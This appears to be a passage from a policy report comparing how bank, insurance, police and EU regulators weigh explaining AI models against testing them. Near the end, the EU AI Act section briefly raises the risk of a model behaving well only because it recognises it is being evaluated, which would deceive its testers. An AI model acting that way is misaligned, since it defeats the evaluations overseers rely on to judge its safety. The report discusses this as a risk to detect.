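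Explainability has a small part in the OCC's framework. Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists it as one of nine factors that may affect a system's risk rating, along with others such as whether a decision can be reversed. The summary also notes that the framework creates no new requirements for banks. An examiner may ask why a language model recommended refusing a loan, but the framework itself does not require the bank to be able to answer.

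### Why risk tiers demand most from the least explainable models

Most supervisors expect banks to sort their models into risk tiers and to control the riskier ones more strictly. The rating usually depends on both how important the model's decisions are and how complex it is. Suppose a bank gives each model 1 to 3 points for importance and 1 to 3 for complexity, and requires a full explanation of any model with 5 or more. A loan scorecard, which anyone can read, gets 3 + 1 = 4 and needs no full explanation. A deep network for the same loans gets 3 + 3 = 6, so the bank must explain it fully, which nobody can do.

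Pérez-Cruz and colleagues noticed this effect in existing guidelines and called it somewhat ironic. The effect is partly deliberate. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, lists lack of explainability among the things that make a model complex.

Supervisors have good reason to examine a model more closely when its faults are harder to see. This creates a difficulty only if closer examination has to mean more explanation. A supervisor could avoid the difficulty by leaving complexity out of the rating, as the OCC largely does in its November framework, but would then treat a scorecard and a neural network alike whenever they make the same decisions. A supervisor could instead keep complexity in the rating and accept extra tests and limits on use where a full explanation is impossible.

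Ratings based on consequences have their own weakness when a model can do many things. Relins and Birks give the example of a police force that uses a language model to summarise incident reports. This looks like low-risk office work until a supervisor reads a summary to decide whether a vulnerable person needs protection. They argue that the stakes depend on where an output goes within the organisation, and nobody may know that when the tool gets its rating.

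### Limited waivers for clearly better models

In their 2025 paper for the Financial Stability Institute, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose a way to accept some models that banks cannot fully explain. The standard of explanation would depend first on how a model is used. A model that decides on loans would need a better explanation than one that sorts internal documents, because customers and regulators may want an account of its decisions and its mistakes would be serious. For critical activities, supervisors could ask for a readable model or, failing that, for several explanation methods used together. The paper does not resolve the problem that different methods often rank the same factors in opposite orders.

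A bank that wants to use a complex model would have to justify it by comparing it with simpler challenger models in scenarios with very different inputs. A lender that used an opaque correction to make its credit model more accurate, as Kanziga and colleagues did, might also have to show that the accuracy gain would last through a recession.

If a model is "unambiguously and significantly better" but falls short of the standard for explanations, the supervisor could grant a waiver. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would allow this only where the shortfall is limited, and would take into account how risky the use is. In return, the bank would need safeguards, and each of them has limits:

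- **Stability tests**, sometimes by outsiders, check that the outputs stay consistent under varying conditions. A network that always penalises the same postcode would pass.
- **Monitoring** compares outputs with expectations while the model is in use. It depends on how soon the outcomes arrive.
- **Human oversight** puts a person in a position to overrule the model. But in one of the experiments that Buijsman reviews, recruiters seemed to make less effort when their system was more accurate.
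- **Circuit breakers** stop the model automatically in extreme or unexpected situations. They react only to what somebody has chosen to measure.

Slow outcomes are a particular problem in lending. If a lender makes 10,000 loans a month and needs a year to see which borrowers default, it will have made about 120,000 loans before it has full results for the first month. A circuit breaker would need an earlier signal, such as a sudden rise in approvals or applicants unlike those in the training data. The lender would also need to keep a replacement available so that it could stop using the model quickly.

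To work out how much capital it needs (shareholders' money that absorbs losses), a bank may calculate the risk of its loans with a standard formula or with its own approved model. Under the international Basel III rules, the result from its own models cannot count as less than 72.5 per cent of the standard result. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest raising this minimum for models that are hard to explain, or limiting those models to certain kinds of loans.

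Take a bank with a single portfolio, a capital requirement of 8 per cent and a network that finds half as much risk as the standard formula. The 85 per cent floor is an invented figure:

| Basis | Risk-weighted loans | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | £100 million | £8.0 million |
| The network alone | £50 million | £4.0 million |
| The network with the 72.5% floor | £72.5 million | £5.8 million |
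| The network with an 85% floor | £85 million | £6.8 million |

A higher floor limits the damage if the network is wrong and makes opacity costly for the bank, but it doesn't make the network easier to understand. This is a sensible way to deal with a risk that nobody can measure well. However, it works only for losses that capital can absorb, so it would not help an applicant whom the network had wrongly refused.

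The waiver may also exclude the models that need it most. To decide whether the shortfall is limited, a supervisor would have to measure how good the explanations are, and there is no accepted way to do this. A supervisor who applied the condition strictly would seldom grant the waiver to a large deep network, while a lenient one would base the decision on the test results and the safeguards.

### Canada, the United Arab Emirates and insurance

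Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, asks more directly for understanding. In the 2023 draft of its guideline on models, E-23, it expected validators to make sure that the relevant people could understand a model. The final guideline, published in September 2025, takes effect on 1 May 2027. Its definition of a model includes AI and machine learning methods, with no exception for generative AI, so Canadian banks will have to put language models through the same process as their credit models. American supervisors have not yet told banks what they want for language models.

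Supervisors differ most over models that banks buy, whose design the seller may keep secret. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half the firms had only a partial understanding of the AI they used because it came from third parties. For these models, the 2011 American guidance allowed banks to rely more on benchmarking and on sensitivity analysis, which checks how outputs respond to changed inputs. Japan's Financial Services Agency concedes that a bank may have to validate such a model with the best information it can get. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is much stricter and says a bank must not consider a purchased model fit for purpose unless the bank fully understands it. Taken literally, this would rule out all commercial language models, since even their developers do not fully understand them.

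The International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which sets standards for insurance regulators, offers a series of fallbacks. An insurer could use complex AI only to challenge and refine a traditional model, or release it with tools such as SHAP. If the risk is high or the tools are too limited, it could consider a simpler model. This is close to Rudin's advice for high-risk uses, except that the insurer only has to consider the simpler model. If the insurer cannot achieve the desired level of explanation, it should consider other controls, such as human oversight and better data management.

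### Google's case for outcome tests

Technology companies have argued for giving tests priority. In its white paper *Applying model risk management guidance to artificial intelligence/machine learning-based risk models* (2023), Google asks banking authorities to recognise extensive, continuing tests of outcomes as "primary" evidence that a model is sound. It limits the argument to models that detect fraud, money laundering and similar risks, and excludes credit decisions and generative AI.

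The argument compares two detectors of money laundering. One follows written rules, such as flagging several transfers in round amounts, so a reviewer who traces an alarm to its rule learns something about how good the system is. The other learns patterns from data and has no such rules. An explanation method can show which features of a transaction set off the alarm, but not whether the detector as a whole does its job. For that, Google recommends four kinds of test:

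- Run the new model on past cases with known outcomes.
- Give it selected or invented cases where an analyst knows what the answer should be.
- Feed it invalid or hostile data to see whether it breaks.
- Run earlier versions on the latest data and investigate where they differ from the current one.

Google has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells AI to banks and can keep more of its design secret if tests are the main evidence. In the same paper, it argues that sellers should not have to disclose proprietary details such as a model's code.

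The argument is still worth considering, and its point about single explanations is right. But money laundering is an awkward example for it, because a bank rarely learns which cases it missed. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 of a million transactions and investigators confirm 200 of them. The detector caught half the laundering if 400 of the million transactions involved it, but only 5 per cent if 4,000 did. The bank's records could look the same either way. Tests on past cases have the same problem, since most known cases are ones an older system found. Invented cases help only with schemes an analyst has thought of.

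### Monitoring a bank's models from the inside

Researchers at Barclays have tried to bring mechanistic interpretability into a bank's controls. Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026) interviewed two of the bank's quantitative analysts in October about their method for using it to monitor AI, in *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, a podcast for the trade publication Risk.net. The work is an early sign that people outside the AI companies want to use these techniques for routine oversight.

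Any method of this kind needs a model's activations. A bank can record them if it runs an open model on its own computers, but not if it sends requests to a commercial model through the seller's interface. Relins and Birks make the same point about police forces, and they think commercial developers are unlikely to open up their models. A bank that wanted to monitor activations might therefore have to choose a weaker open model, or persuade the seller to do the monitoring and report the results.

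### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as credit assessment have been postponed to 2 December 2027. Providers will then have to test a system before release against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and document its general logic and main design choices. The system must also be transparent enough for the lender to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The Act doesn't define how interpretable the output must be, and a deep network with good supporting information could probably qualify.

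For general-purpose models, the law relies much more heavily on testing. Every provider of a commercial general-purpose model must document its architecture, training and test results. The Act classes the most capable models as carrying systemic risk, and presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must also evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, where testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They must reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with an extra two years for models already on the market by then, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

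None of these provisions requires a provider to explain individual outputs or identify the computations inside a model. But the Commission may evaluate a model and demand access to it, including its source code. As in the planted-fault studies, better access can strengthen a test without anyone having to explain the network.

A code of practice from July 2025 gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think this form partly makes up for what banks are not told about the models they buy. The safety chapter covers models with systemic risk. Companies that sign it commit to bringing out a model's full abilities during evaluations, reducing the chance that the model deceives the testers, and justifying to the Commission why the remaining risk is acceptable. Interpretability has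 a marginal place in the code, which mentions transparency into a model's chain of thought only as an example of an emerging safety measure.

In practice, the duty to test may make interpretability necessary. To reduce deception during evaluations, a company has to find out whether its model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. Anthropic looked inside the network to investigate this. Developers may have to do the same, even under a rule that mentions only evaluation, if they find no other convincing way to rule out such deception.

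### A pause for the police, and public money for research

Relins and Birks describe explainability for general-purpose models as "an experimental research programme" rather than a way of giving assurance. They propose that official guidance separate narrow models from general-purpose ones and state which provisions apply to each. A product built on a general-purpose model would count as general-purpose however narrow its task looks, as would a longer process that uses such a model for a single step. SR 26-2 makes a similar distinction but provides little guidance for general-purpose models.

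They also doubt that human review can fill the gap. To find a mistake in a model's summary of the evidence, an officer would have to know what a correct summary contains, and an officer who has to work that out saves no time by using the model. This objection is strong where officers must check every summary, but weaker where the force only needs an error rate, because officers can then check a random sample thoroughly. Sampling would not protect a person affected by an incorrect summary outside the sample.

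Relins and Birks want police forces to use a narrow tool wherever one will do the job. They recommend a pause for general-purpose models until researchers have methods for evaluating particular police tasks and enough findings to describe how the models behave in them. This condition concerns testing, so it could be met while the models remain opaque. They want an independent national body to produce the evidence and decide when it is sufficient, partly because forces that have already bought a system would find it hard to give up.

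Another response is to pay for better explanations. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy fellow argues that AI may match human abilities years before anyone can reliably understand it. Governments would then have to choose between using powerful systems they do not understand and falling behind. The memo recommends that the federal government:

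- fund interpretability research through grants, prizes and tax credits
- make research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups, which would look for weaknesses in systems meant for high-stakes uses and try to repair them
- favour more interpretable systems when it buys AI, by counting a lack of understanding as part of the cost

The memo presents interpretability as an uncertain investment with a high possible return and also calls for tests and other controls, so the case for funding it does not depend on its success. Public money could also support research that companies have little commercial reason to do or publish. The purchasing rule is harder to justify for now, because an agency would need to rank systems by how interpretable they are, and the memo acknowledges that standard measures may be premature. Without such measures, sellers might compete to offer the most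 convincing explanations, faithful or not.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | What must be explained | What must be tested | What happens when explanation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance, SR 26-2 (not binding; excludes generative and agentic AI) | The model's purpose, assumptions, data and main design choices | Performance before use, outcomes and continued performance | The bank can use benchmarking instead |
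| OCC framework for examiners, mainly for generative and agentic AI (not binding) | Nothing specific; explainability is one factor in the risk rating | Depends on how much the use matters | The bank may limit autonomy or add human oversight |
| Canada, E-23 (from May 2027) | The model, to the people concerned with it, according to the 2023 draft | Validation and monitoring, scaled to risk | No fixed consequence; controls depend on the risk rating |
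| United Arab Emirates, purchased models | The whole model, to the bank | Validation and monitoring | The model is not fit for purpose |
| International insurance guidance | Outcomes that matter to customers or to solvency | Validation, including behaviour in unexpected conditions | Consider a simpler model, or human oversight and other controls |
| Financial Stability Institute (proposal) | More for riskier uses | Performance against simpler models, and stability | A limited waiver with safeguards, if the model is clearly better |
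| EU AI Act, high-risk uses (from December 2027) | Enough for the user to interpret the output | Accuracy and robustness, against thresholds fixed in advance | The provider must correct a system that breaks the rules, or withdraw it |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk (enforceable since August 2026) | Architecture, training and test methods, but not individual outputs | Abilities and risks, including adversarial testing | Nothing by itself; the Commission can act on the risks |
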